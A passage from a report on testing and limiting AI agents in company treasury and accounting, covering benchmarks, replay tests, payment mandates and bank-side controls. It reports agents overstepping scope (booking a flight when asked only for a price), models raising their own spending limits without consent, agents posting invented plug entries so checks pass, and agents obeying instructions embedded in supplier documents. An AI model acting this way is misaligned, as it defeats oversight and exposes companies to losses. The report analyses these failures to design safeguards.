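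Claude Fable 5 did best on average, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. But models got tasks completely right much less often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest share of tasks it got completely right at least once in eight attempts, at 21.5%. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

These scores probably understate how well an agent would handle a routine certificate. Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which three slightly older models had scored poorly, and a certificate repeats the same calculation every quarter. But they left out external reporting, tax and the consolidation of several companies' accounts, all of which Brackwell needs. They also left out tasks that require asking a colleague, as an agent should if it is unsure whether £0.4m of legal fees counts as a one-off cost.

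The models rarely failed because they lacked the right document. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, while none came from misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In others, a model calculated a correct intermediate figure and then dropped or contradicted it.

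*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the erroneous attempts came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement, and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For eight agents based on other models, the split was 52% and 47%. In one error, an agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month because the pay schedule was bi-weekly. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes are ones that checking the formulas won't find.

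Better software around the model doesn't seem to solve this. Ramp's setup let a model delegate work to helper agents and blocked repeated tool calls, but it raised the average score in Benchek and colleagues' test by only 1.2 percentage points. A larger budget helped some models. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 to spend on each task and 55.2% with $50, of which it used about $32. That is cheap for a quarterly certificate, so Brackwell has little reason to set a low budget.

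AI models also did better on simple work than on complex work in tests by DualEntry, which sells accounting software. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* reports scores above 90% on structured tasks but 50–62% on complex workflows. In a later round, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model scored above 85%.

The results look better when accountants stay involved. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study of firms using AI bookkeeping tools, in which accountants finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner with no loss of quality. It also reports that Digits, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions, and none classified more than 70% correctly. Digits says its own system did better, partly because it allowed only categories in the client's list of accounts. Digits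 was promoting its product, but the method is sensible, and Brackwell's fixed list of add-backs would work similarly.

### Errors that pass the checks

An agent rewarded for making the books balance has an incentive to invent an entry that closes the gap. Human bookkeepers do this too, and call it a plug entry. If Brackwell's ledger shows £37,400 more cash than the bank does, the agent could post £37,400 of "bank charges" and the reconciliation would pass. To guard against this, the company can require an external document, such as a bank statement line or a supplier's invoice, for every entry the agent posts after it first finds a difference. Ordinary code can list the entries that lack one. The agent should also be allowed to report the £37,400 as unexplained and leave it open. According to EY, automated matching typically clears 80–90% of items, so a person would have to review only the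 rest.

Outdated rules are harder to spot because the report looks just like last year's, which was correct. The British payment-practices rules changed three times in 2025. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January, companies must report the total value of their payments and the share that they paid late because of a dispute. For years beginning on or after 1 April, companies with certain construction contracts must also report on retentions, which are money held back from a builder until the work proves sound. On 6 April, the turnover threshold rose from £36m to £54m. When a company tests whether it must file, it also applies the new size thresholds to the two preceding years. A Brackwell subsidiary with £45m of turnover, £22m of assets and 200 employees would have had to report under the old thresholds but not under the new ones.

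An agent can also apply a rule too soon. The *Commercial Payments Bill overview* describes a British bill that would limit payment terms to 60 days and add to large companies' reports, which would have to disclose the late-payment interest they had paid and still owed, according to Mondaq's *How The Commercial Payments Bill Could Change Business Payment Practices*. An agent searching the web would find many law firms explaining these duties, but in the autumn of 2026 the bill was still in the House of Lords and had "a long way to go", according to Eversheds Sutherland's *The Commercial Payments Bill* (2026). The agent should therefore store each rule with the date it took effect, the financial years it covers and a link to the official text. Before each filing, the agent compares its copy with the current official page and stops if the text has changed. For the certificate, the official text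 is the signed loan agreement with all its amendments.

Errors in reports are hardest to spot when the reports agree with each other. In an example from Benchek and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check a fictional law firm's account for costs paid on behalf of clients. The detailed record and the main ledger both showed $0.00, so the model concluded that they reconciled and no adjustment was needed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of in that account, so the same entry was missing from both records. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the addendum that said how to treat them. An agent that read Brackwell's loan agreement but not the amendment containing the 10% cap would make the same mistake.

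Brackwell could send four certificates in a row with £3m of add-backs, and the bank's software would find nothing odd because each would match the one before it. A repeated error in the payment figures could be just as hard to spot. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, many large British companies must also publish payment data in their annual directors' report, according to CMS's *New reporting requirements on suppliers’ payment practices and performance*. If the agent measured every invoice from the day it entered the accounting software, both publications would show the same understated average payment time. Under the *Guidance to reporting on payment data in directors' reports*, the auditors must state whether the directors' report is consistent with the audited accounts and whether they have found material misstatements in it. They might miss this error, since the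 accounts come from the same software.

A person can check an important figure by rebuilding it from a source that the reports don't share. For payment times, they can look up when a few dozen invoices arrived by email. For EBITDA, they can work from the signed agreement and the ledger before seeing the agent's answer, at least for the first certificate and after every amendment.

A second AI model is a weaker check. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from rival companies, both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole business. Running the agent several times still helps, because the models often gave different answers to the same task. If one run puts Brackwell's leverage at 3.0 and another at 3.18, the treasurer knows to check the agreement. But all the runs may miss the cap and report 3.0.

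## Testing an agent before it gets authority

Before any lender sees a certificate, Brackwell can test its agent on the records for a past quarter and compare the result with a certificate that a lawyer has checked. The comparison can reveal that the agent ignores the cap on add-backs. The same approach works for most of the agent's other jobs. Testing should start with old records, where mistakes cost nothing, and move to live accounts last, because mistakes there are expensive.

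### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent may do | Length of test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Read old records and propose actions | 500 past working days and 40 invented problem days, five runs of each | No forbidden action, every invented problem caught in all five runs, and total cost no higher than a nightly sweep's |
| Shadow | Read live accounts and write a plan that nobody carries out | One quarter, about 60 working days | No forbidden proposal, a plan ready before the bank's cut-off on at least 58 days, and plans at least as good as the treasurer's where the two differ |
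| Small sums | Move up to £50,000 at a time between two of the company's own accounts | 300 transfers | No duplicate, wrong account or wrong amount, and every transfer matched to both bank statements by the next morning |
| Wider authority | Use one new power at a time | 300 actions for each new power | The same as for small sums |

These marks are judgements made for Brackwell, and a company without an overdraft to cover mistakes should set stricter ones. A forbidden action is anything outside the agent's instructions, such as a transfer from an account not on the approved list.

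In a replay, the agent must see only what the company knew that morning, so it can't use today's ledger, which contains later corrections. If an invoice arrived on 3 March and a clerk entered it on 9 March, an agent replaying 4 March should be able to find it in the mailbox but not in the accounts. If the agent would have moved £2m when the treasurer moved £3m, ordinary code can recalculate the later balances, because customers would have paid on the same days either way. Replay is of little use for loan negotiations, because nobody can work out how a lender would have replied to an email that Brackwell never sent. The bargaining experiments only partly make up for this.

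The invented days cover events that two ordinary years may not contain, such as a failed bank feed, a forged change of a supplier's bank details or the big customer's bankruptcy. Each day needs several runs because the agent may act differently each time. The agent is marked on cost because one that never moved money would make no forbidden transfers but would leave Brackwell's overdraft in place, at £575 a day.

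In the shadow stage, the treasurer should write her own plan before she sees the agent's. Otherwise the test partly measures how persuasive the agent is. Someone else then compares the two plans without knowing who wrote which. Sixty days are too few to estimate a low error rate, but they will expose problems that don't appear in clean historical files, such as a balance that arrives an hour late every Monday.

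Small transfers test the bank connection, including lost confirmations and returned payments, but not everything that can happen with large ones. A £50,000 transfer probably won't trigger the fraud checks that three payments of £1m might, and it won't leave a subsidiary without enough cash to pay wages. The last stage therefore gives the agent one new power at a time, such as a higher transfer limit, access to another bank or permission to act at night.

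### How much a clean record proves

If an agent makes no serious mistake in a number of independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at 95% confidence. After 500 working days without a serious mistake, that upper limit is 0.6% a day, or about one serious mistake every eight months. Running each day five times doesn't give 2,500 independent trials, because the invoices and balances are the same each time.

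The same rule helps to set a payment limit. Suppose Brackwell's agent has made 300 supplier payments without a mistake, so up to 1% of its payments could be wrong. The agent will make 1,000 payments a year. Brackwell expects to recover half the money from a bad payment and can accept an expected loss of £50,000 a year.

Largest payment = £50,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1% × 50%) = £10,000

Raising the limit to £100,000 would require an error rate of 0.1%, which would take 3,000 payments without an error, or three years' worth, to demonstrate. A separate check that catches nine in ten bad payments would have the same effect immediately. Testing can therefore justify small limits fairly quickly, but large limits need checks outside the agent.

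### EnterpriseArena

EnterpriseArena, published in March 2026, tests whether a language model can keep a company solvent for years. The model acts as finance chief of a simulated consumer lender that starts with $15m in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers. Each run lasts up to 132 months but ends early if cash falls below zero. In this simulation, GPT-5.4 wrongly relied on a forecasting tool, as described in the forecasting section.

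Each month the model can look up the cash balance, company documents and market data, or run a forecast. It must then end the month by requesting funding, closing the books or passing. Investors and lenders may refuse a request. If they agree, the company gets 70% to 100% of the amount, one to six months later, so if the model waits for a crisis before asking, the company may go bankrupt before the money arrives. The economy follows real American data from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised. The software wipes the model's conversation every month, and only the model's saved notes carry over.

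The researchers tested eleven models, usually in five runs each, and two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. A surviving company's score is five times its last year's revenue plus its cash, minus $5,000 for each lookup. A bankrupt company scores zero.

| | Runs that survived | Average months | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | $152.2m |
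| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $78.8m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $26.1m |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | $29.2m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | $20.0m |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 68 | $16.1m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $16.0m |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small, Mixtral | 0% | 38 to 50 | 0 |

The researchers write that 16% of the model runs survived, but the eleven survival rates in their table average 19%. The 16% may leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the other ten models average exactly that. Gemini's 50% is also odd, because half of five runs is not a whole number. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that most runs ended in bankruptcy.

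GPT-5.4 failed because it took no action in 99% of months, and in most runs it made no funding request before the cash ran out. In one run it had $0.55m left but described cash as healthy at $6.3m, the previous month's balance. Qwen3.5-397B did plenty of analysis but hardly acted on it. In one run it made 13 forecasts in the last nine months and asked for money only when $261,000 remained. A test that scored the quality of each model's monthly reasoning, or counted only wrong payments, could have missed these failures.

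The human experts built up more than $150m in cash during the first 20 months, before conditions worsened. However, their 100% survival rate comes from only two runs, and the spread of the figures implies that they borrowed about $152m in one and nothing in the other. The best model's 80% is also imprecise, because four successes in five runs are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. That is too little evidence to conclude that a small model like Qwen3.5-9B manages a company's finances better than a large one.

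### Reruns and newer models

The original test left out Anthropic's larger models and predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation 50 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived 44% of its runs, Grok 4.1 Fast 26%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash none. Their simulator has three scheduled crises and seems to differ from the original in other ways, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 50% to 6% doesn't show that its first result was due to chance. The new figures are more reliable because they come from more runs.

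Gemini 3.5 Flash made 19 lookups a month, more than any other model, and raised no money. Another agent, which kept a running summary of past events, decided to raise $18m but then requested $18. In a treasury, an agent could make the opposite mistake and request $18m when it meant $18. A replay can catch this sort of error with little effort.

Newer models have run other simulated companies. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave models a software start-up with $1m in cash and 500 days to run it. Judged by the best of each model's three runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1m, and no model matched a program that follows fixed rules. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where agents including GPT-6 Astra run competing companies, three agents had a positive average score. Models have clearly improved since GPT-5.4, but they are still poorly suited to running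 a whole company for months.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

Most treasury work is closer to making a purchase correctly than to running a company for eleven years. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a budget of a few cents per task and had them buy financial data from simulated sellers. The models made real payments in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. Ordinary code compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivered data and the agent's expense report.

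Of the 80 payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation, 27 tested staying within a budget, and 26 involved sellers who set traps. For example, a seller might charge more than its listed price or ask the agent to pay again for data it already had. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once.

| | All 80 tasks | The 26 trap tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 96.2% |
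| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 7.7% |

Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller repeated a charge. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company and with the same version number, paid all nine. In one task, both had made the same 12 purchases when a seller asked for another $0.001 for a sheet they had already paid for. Sonnet paid, bringing its total to $0.013. Opus bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022, so a company that judged the agents by total spending would have preferred Sonnet.

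Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, an agent-payments company that runs the gateway the models used. They have an interest in the subject, but no obvious interest in making agents look bad. A more important weakness is that each model attempted each task only once. GPT-6 Astra made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, but its true error rate could still be nearly 4%. The sellers were invented and the sums tiny, so the results can't show how an agent would respond to a forged £400,000 invoice that appears to come from a supplier it has paid for years.

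### Why average success misleads

Clearing Brackwell's overdraft might take 30 steps, from reading each balance to matching the final bank statements. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 30 right only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). In a year of 250 working days, that means about 65 mornings with at least one error. To get the whole job right 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.97% of the time.

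If code checks the work between steps and corrects nine errors in ten, the success rate for the whole job rises from 74% to 97%. Errors tend to cluster, so simple multiplication can underestimate the success rate. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulation of emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 24.8% of single attempts and completed 13.8% of the tasks three times out of three. If errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 1.5%. The model did some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so the 24.8% average doesn't describe its performance on either group.

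Brackwell should therefore split its replay results by type of day. An agent that handled every ordinary day well but failed on all ten days when a big customer paid late would still score 98% over 500 days. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.5% on the payment tasks overall, passing every budget task but barely a quarter of the tasks with traps.

Averages can also hide how much results vary from run to run. Claude Haiku 4.5's average of $20m in EnterpriseArena came from one run worth about $100m and four bankruptcies. GLM-5 also went bankrupt four times, and its only surviving run was worth about $146m, close to the human average.

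A simple average also ignores the money at stake. In the research part of the Agent Money Benchmark, where models answered questions about live markets, GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available marks. When each question was weighted by what it cost to answer, that figure rose to 65.5%, because the model did worst on the questions it spent most on. Brackwell should track the value of its agent's errors as well as their number, since one wrong payment of £2m matters more than fifty wrong payments of £200.

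METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate drops to a given level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% reliability but only about 3 hours for 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% figure would matter more to a treasurer because it means the model fails about one in five three-hour jobs, even though a vendor could truthfully say that it completes two-day jobs.

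She would also want far better than 80% reliability. A standard S-shaped curve drawn through METR's two figures reaches 99% reliability at tasks of about four minutes. This is a crude extrapolation from a different kind of work, not a forecast for treasury, but it shows how quickly tasks must get shorter as the required reliability rises.

### Staying within scope

An agent can do a job well and still do something nobody asked for. In a test described by Lu and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3.5 Flash for the price of an economy-class flight. The agent found a $220 fare, then went on to the payment and booking steps. Likewise, if Brackwell's treasurer asked what it would cost to draw £2m on the revolver, she wouldn't want the agent to draw the money.

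More capable models may still have this problem. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). We don't know how that model would have behaved with a bank login. But if its developer didn't trust it to stay within scope, a customer shouldn't assume that a good forecasting score shows an agent will do so.

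Replaying ordinary days won't show much about whether an agent stays within its authority, because the agent seldom has a reason to exceed it. Some of the invented days should include a reason. For example, the wage payments will fail unless the agent finds £1m, and the only spare £1m is in a subsidiary whose account isn't on the approved list. Or someone has left the login that releases payments in a shared folder. In both cases the agent should stop and call a person. The test should record what the agent tries to do even when the software blocks it. A single attempt, even a blocked one, is enough to fail the agent, because only the block prevented the transfer.

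### When to test again

A new model should go through all the stages again, even if it comes from the same supplier. An upgrade can help, as when Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Fable 5.1 on the payment tasks. But an employee who switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 to cut the cost per task from $0.76 to $0.44 would have replaced an agent that refused every repeat charge with one that paid them all. Brackwell's contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change. Some changes will still go unannounced, which is one reason to keep monitoring the agent after release.

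Changing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its model. Lu and colleagues had a language model write a procedure for running the simulated lender and revise it over ten rounds. The final version told the agent to reread its notes, check the cash, forecast how long it would last and look at the market before deciding whether to raise money. With this procedure, Gemini 3.5 Flash's survival rate rose from 0% to 85% in 20 test runs.

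Instructions that look sensible can also make an agent perform worse. One revision lowered the cash level at which the agent should ask for money. It worked in some of the practice runs but cut survival in separate validation runs from 80% to 65%, and the software rejected it. In a different test, of following instructions over a long conversation, a procedure written by human experts cut success from 87.5% to 58.9%. A treasurer who adds even one line to the prompt should therefore rerun the replay, including the invented days unrelated to that line.

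Cost doesn't justify skipping the replay. Brackwell's has 2,700 runs, which would cost about $3,100 at GPT-6 Astra's $1.15 per payment task. A replayed treasury day probably involves more reading than a payment task, but even at five times the price, the replay would cost less than a month of the interest saved by clearing the overdraft.

A new bank connection calls for a shorter retest, with a few weeks of shadowing and another 300 small transfers at that bank. Banks may differ on whether a balance includes uncleared payments, and an agent that has learned one convention will misread the other. Any new power needs new scope tests, because an agent may have left the revolver alone only because it had no access to it.

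### Are narrow tasks easier?

A vendor could fairly object that nobody proposes to let an agent run a lender for eleven years. Brackwell wants the agent to move cash between listed accounts, with a known balance before and after, and wants code to check the result. Some evidence supports this objection. All 12 models in the Agent Money Benchmark passed a task with four purchases and a simple valuation, and they succeeded in 304 of 324 budget runs. The best three passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks.

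But those tasks were narrow and well instrumented too, and nine models still fell for a trap. Keeping the monthly books in AccountingBench was also a well-defined job, and errors still built up. A task that a company considers routine may still be hard for a model. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), which tests core financial analyst tasks, the best model scored 65.4% in October. Written procedures aren't always enough for a weak model to succeed. In the main comparison by Lu and colleagues, which apparently used a different version of the procedure, Gemini 3.5 Flash still went bankrupt in all 50 runs.

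The objection is strongest where code can check the whole result. A list of receipts would have stopped the repeat charges, and a comparison with the price list would have stopped the overcharging. Together these made up 112 of the 141 times an agent fell for a trap. But the easier a task is to specify and check, the less it needs an agent. A sweep can already repay Brackwell's overdraft, and a fixed program beat every model in CEO-BENCH.

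A two-year replay might contain only a dozen mornings that need an agent because an email or a contract changes the right answer. Even if the agent got all twelve right, its true error rate could be as high as 22%. Brackwell would have to invent a few hundred more such mornings, with different customers, amounts and excuses, to learn much about how its agent handles them.

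## Setting authority limits and enforcing them at the bank

A few hundred error-free test payments justify only a small payment limit. For a larger limit, Brackwell depends on controls that still work when the agent is wrong. The treasurer should first write the agent's mandate, which states exactly what the agent may do, and finish it before the agent gets a bank login.

### Writing the mandate

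Suppose she writes, "Manage the group's cash prudently, pay suppliers on time, and never pay more than £250,000 at once." A colleague would know roughly what she meant, but no program can test whether a payment is prudent, and the £250,000 limit restricts much less than it seems to.

It is better to write a separate permission for each power. The one for moving cash within the group might read:

> The agent may move up to £1m in any 24 hours from accounts A, B and C to the parent's main account. It must leave each subsidiary enough for the wages and taxes due in the next five working days. Between 6pm and 8am it may make a transfer only if a payment due before 9am would otherwise fail. This permission ends on 31 March.

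An agent's written authority limit covers the action, the accounts, the counterparty, the amount, the hours and the expiry date. Ordinary code can check each of these terms against the transfer instruction, the balances and the calendar. A clause that code can't check is only guidance, and a person has to judge whether the agent followed it. Payments to outsiders also need a limit per transaction.

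The expiry date forces somebody to review the permission. Without one, an agent may still have access next year to an account it needed for one week in March. The mandate should also name the model version that passed the tests.

Some decisions stay with people whatever the amount. These include changing a payee's bank details, opening an account, agreeing or cancelling a facility, trading derivatives, giving a guarantee and signing a statement to a lender or an authority. The agent can't change its own mandate or pass its powers to another program. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that an agent may rely on outside data providers, payment software or other agents. A company therefore has to check both that the first user had permission and that every step with financial consequences stayed within the mandate.

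### What a £250,000 limit lets through

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. Forty payments of £250,000 add up to £10m, and an agent could send them within minutes. Brackwell doesn't have £10m in its accounts, so the possible loss depends on how much the agent can borrow.

| What the agent can reach | Total | Payments of £250,000 | Leverage if all of it is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
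| Cash in the subsidiaries' accounts | £5m | 20 | 3.43 |
| The same, plus the undrawn overdraft | £7m | 28 | 3.54 |
| The same, plus the undrawn revolver | £27m | 108 | 4.55 |

The overdraft counts even if nobody has given the agent permission to borrow, because any payment from the main account takes that account further below zero. Drawing on the revolver requires notice, so even an agent with permission to draw on it could probably not reach the full £27m in one night. It could do so within days, though, and £27m is nearly four times what it could reach without the revolver.

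Brackwell would breach its covenant long before it ran out of money. On the correct EBITDA of £19.8m, it can add only £1.35m to its net debt without a breach. A sixth lost payment of £250,000 would bring the total loss to £1.5m and leverage to 3.26, which is above the covenant limit.

A daily limit helps, but the loss still depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed.

Largest loss = daily limit × number of daily limits used before someone stops the agent

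The loss can't exceed the funds the agent can access. Suppose the limit is £250,000 a day and a fraudster gains control of the agent on the Thursday evening before Easter, when the treasurer is away until Tuesday morning. Instant payments work all weekend and the limit resets at midnight, so the fraudster can take the full amount on six dates. That comes to £1.5m, enough to break the covenant. If the agent can pay outsiders only during office hours, the fraudster can't send them any money until somebody is at work to notice.

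A rolling 24-hour limit prevents the agent from using one day's allowance at 23:59 and the next day's at 00:01. The running total of payments should include all money going out without subtracting money coming in; otherwise a £1m drawing on the revolver would make room for another £1m of payments. The software should also add up payments to the same supplier, since an agent that can't pay a £400,000 invoice at once might split it in two.

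### Brackwell's mandate

| Job | What the agent may do alone | What a person does | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | Read accounts, invoices and contracts, and issue the forecast | Decides how to respond | A read-only login can't move money |
| Sweeps | Move up to £1m in any 24 hours from listed subsidiaries to the parent, and at night only to stop a payment failing | Releases larger transfers and approves the list | The money stays in the group, and £1m covers a typical overnight rescue |
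| Supplier payments | Match invoices and prepare the payment file | A manager releases it, and two people approve any new or changed payee | The money leaves the group and may not come back |
| Drawdowns | Work out the amount, test the covenant and fill in the request | The treasurer releases it | A drawing puts up to £20m more within reach, and the notice period leaves time for a check |
| Loan terms | Compare offers, draft replies and send documents from an approved list | The treasurer releases any message with a term in it, the finance chief decides and authorised signatories sign | One changed covenant can cost more than years of lower interest |
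| Filings | Collect the figures, draft the report and build the evidence file | Directors sign the certificate, and a person submits it | Lenders and authorities act on the figures once they have them |

The permissions run for three months. The last row doesn't cover derivative trade reports, which fixed software can send.

The supplier row is stricter than the test arithmetic, which supported payments of up to £10,000, because letting the agent release them would save very little. If a manager spends two minutes on each of 1,000 payments a year, and her time costs £60 an hour, the agent would save £2,000 a year. If every payment is for £10,000 and the company recovers half of each bad one, the expected loss is £50,000 a year at a 1% error rate, the highest consistent with the test. Even at a tenth of that rate, it is £5,000. The agent saves money only if it gets fewer than one payment in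 2,500 wrong, and showing that would take about 7,500 payments without an error.

A second reason for the drawdown row is that a drawing request usually repeats the borrower's assurance that it isn't in default. Brackwell's agent has already overstated EBITDA once, so a person should take responsibility for that assurance.

### Why the agent's instructions aren't enough

The agent's instructions should include its limits so that it spends less time on plans it can't carry out. But the model processes those instructions as text, along with emails, invoices and its own earlier notes. It may misinterpret a limit, lose track of the running total or follow a conflicting instruction in a supplier's document. The bank enforces a payment limit by comparing two numbers, and the wording of an invoice can't change the result.

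Another reason to keep the limit outside the agent is that two copies running at the same time may each treat the whole £1m allowance as available. The total has to be kept in one place, and the software there has to reserve the amount of each transfer before sending it, so that the second copy can't use the same part of the allowance.

Brackwell can put a small program called a payment gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway, not the agent, holds the bank login. When the agent requests a transfer, the gateway checks the accounts, amount, hour and running total, then either forwards the instruction or refuses it. The bank applies its own limits to the instructions it receives.

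Brackwell needs both sets of checks. If the group uses three banks and each allows the agent £1m a day, the agent can move £3m a day, because no bank can see what the others have sent. Only the gateway can enforce a limit for the whole group. But someone who breaks into the gateway can use its bank logins, and then only the banks' limits remain. The banks' limits should therefore be close to the gateway's.

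Charles Schwab, an American broker and bank, plans a similar separation for outside AI tools. Its proposed connection would let agents read balances but not move money. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that the restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies, since the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself. A treasurer who hears that a product uses a "secure protocol" should therefore ask who sets the permissions and whether the agent can change them.

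If the agent can read the treasurer's mailbox and the bank sends password resets there, the agent could log in as her. If anyone with access to a shared folder can apply an electronic signature to a drawdown request, an agent with that access could do so too. Brackwell should send security messages to a separate mailbox and keep signing tools off any computer the agent uses. It should also require two people to approve any change to the limits or to the list of the group's own accounts. Otherwise a fraudster could add an outside account to that list and steal the cash swept into it.

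### Can the bank tell who is asking?

A bank can apply an agent's limits only if it knows that an instruction comes from the agent. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent logging in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. The agent then has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and there is no separate record of what it did.

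Brackwell's agent therefore needs its own user identity at the bank, with fewer rights than the treasurer's. The bank can then apply lower limits to the agent, and an auditor can see which transfers it requested. The company can also cancel the agent's access without locking the treasurer out.

In October 2026, Axios reported that unvetted agents were accessing American bank accounts (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, customers had in many cases given the agents their login details, and some agents had contacted bank call centres. National Law Review reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Schwab moved to block outside agents from logging in this way, while Wells Fargo allowed them at the customer's own risk.

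These reports show that the problem exists, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that they don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week, which is very few for a firm of its size. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's money from an account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47bn a year.

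The security concern is still reasonable. Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference in June said banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a related gap with shopping agents, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

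US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also raised this problem in Milan on 16 November, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said that large banks already encounter agents trying to act in customers' accounts. The banks can't verify whether such an agent is genuine or whether the account holder has consented.

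Barr's account is weak evidence about company treasuries. He was expressing his own views, named no banks and gave no number of incidents. He was also talking about consumers, whereas company treasuries usually have a negotiated contract with the bank and a list of named users. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* quotes him on agents "attempting to take actions in retail customer accounts".

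Infobae reports that he proposed four safeguards: strict authentication, explicit verification of consent for each specific action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* quotes Barr on models that treat safeguards as obstacles. It also reports that most models in one study could raise their own spending limits without human consent.

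Brackwell and its bank can put the first and third safeguards in place now by giving the agent a separate identity and limits it can't edit. The fourth is much harder to enforce because a bank can't inspect a model's values when a payment arrives.

The second is awkward for a treasury, because if a person has to consent to each transfer, the agent can't make one to cover the wages at 3am while everyone is asleep. A standing permission could solve this if the bank held a copy and compared every instruction with it. The treasurer would have consented in advance to transfers of up to £1m between named accounts, and the bank could verify that each transfer was within those limits. This may be weaker than what Barr has in mind, but it gives the bank much more to check than a password does. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving the account,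 according to IBTimes UK. Brackwell's mandate requires the same for supplier payments.

A technical standard for identifying agents would solve only part of the problem. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, but the bank would still need to verify that the customer agreed to the payment. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that officials want institutions to stay accountable for their own agents and to be able to determine whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

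Brackwell may face rules like those for consumers. National Law Review suggests that banks consider adding terms on agents to their treasury management agreements too. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC, another American bank, has updated its customer agreement so that, from December, outside agents may conduct transactions only with the bank's specific permission. The treasurer should ask her bank for written permission that names the agent's user identity, accounts and limits. She should also ask whether the bank can issue a token, a credential that works only for stated purposes and that either side can revoke, so that the gateway never needs a password with wider powers.

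### Two agents are not two approvers

If two reviewers each catch nine forged invoices in ten and make their mistakes independently, only one forgery in a hundred gets past both.

Two agents built on the same model won't be independent, because they learned from the same data and will tend to accept the same forgeries. If the first agent accepts ten forgeries in a hundred and the second accepts 80% of those, eight still get through despite the second approval.

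A model from another company may do better, but in one case from the accounting tests, models from two rival companies made the same mistake about a lease. The information each reviewer receives probably matters more than the brand of the model. Two different models that read the same forged email have the same false evidence, and so does a manager who sees only the agent's summary and a green tick.

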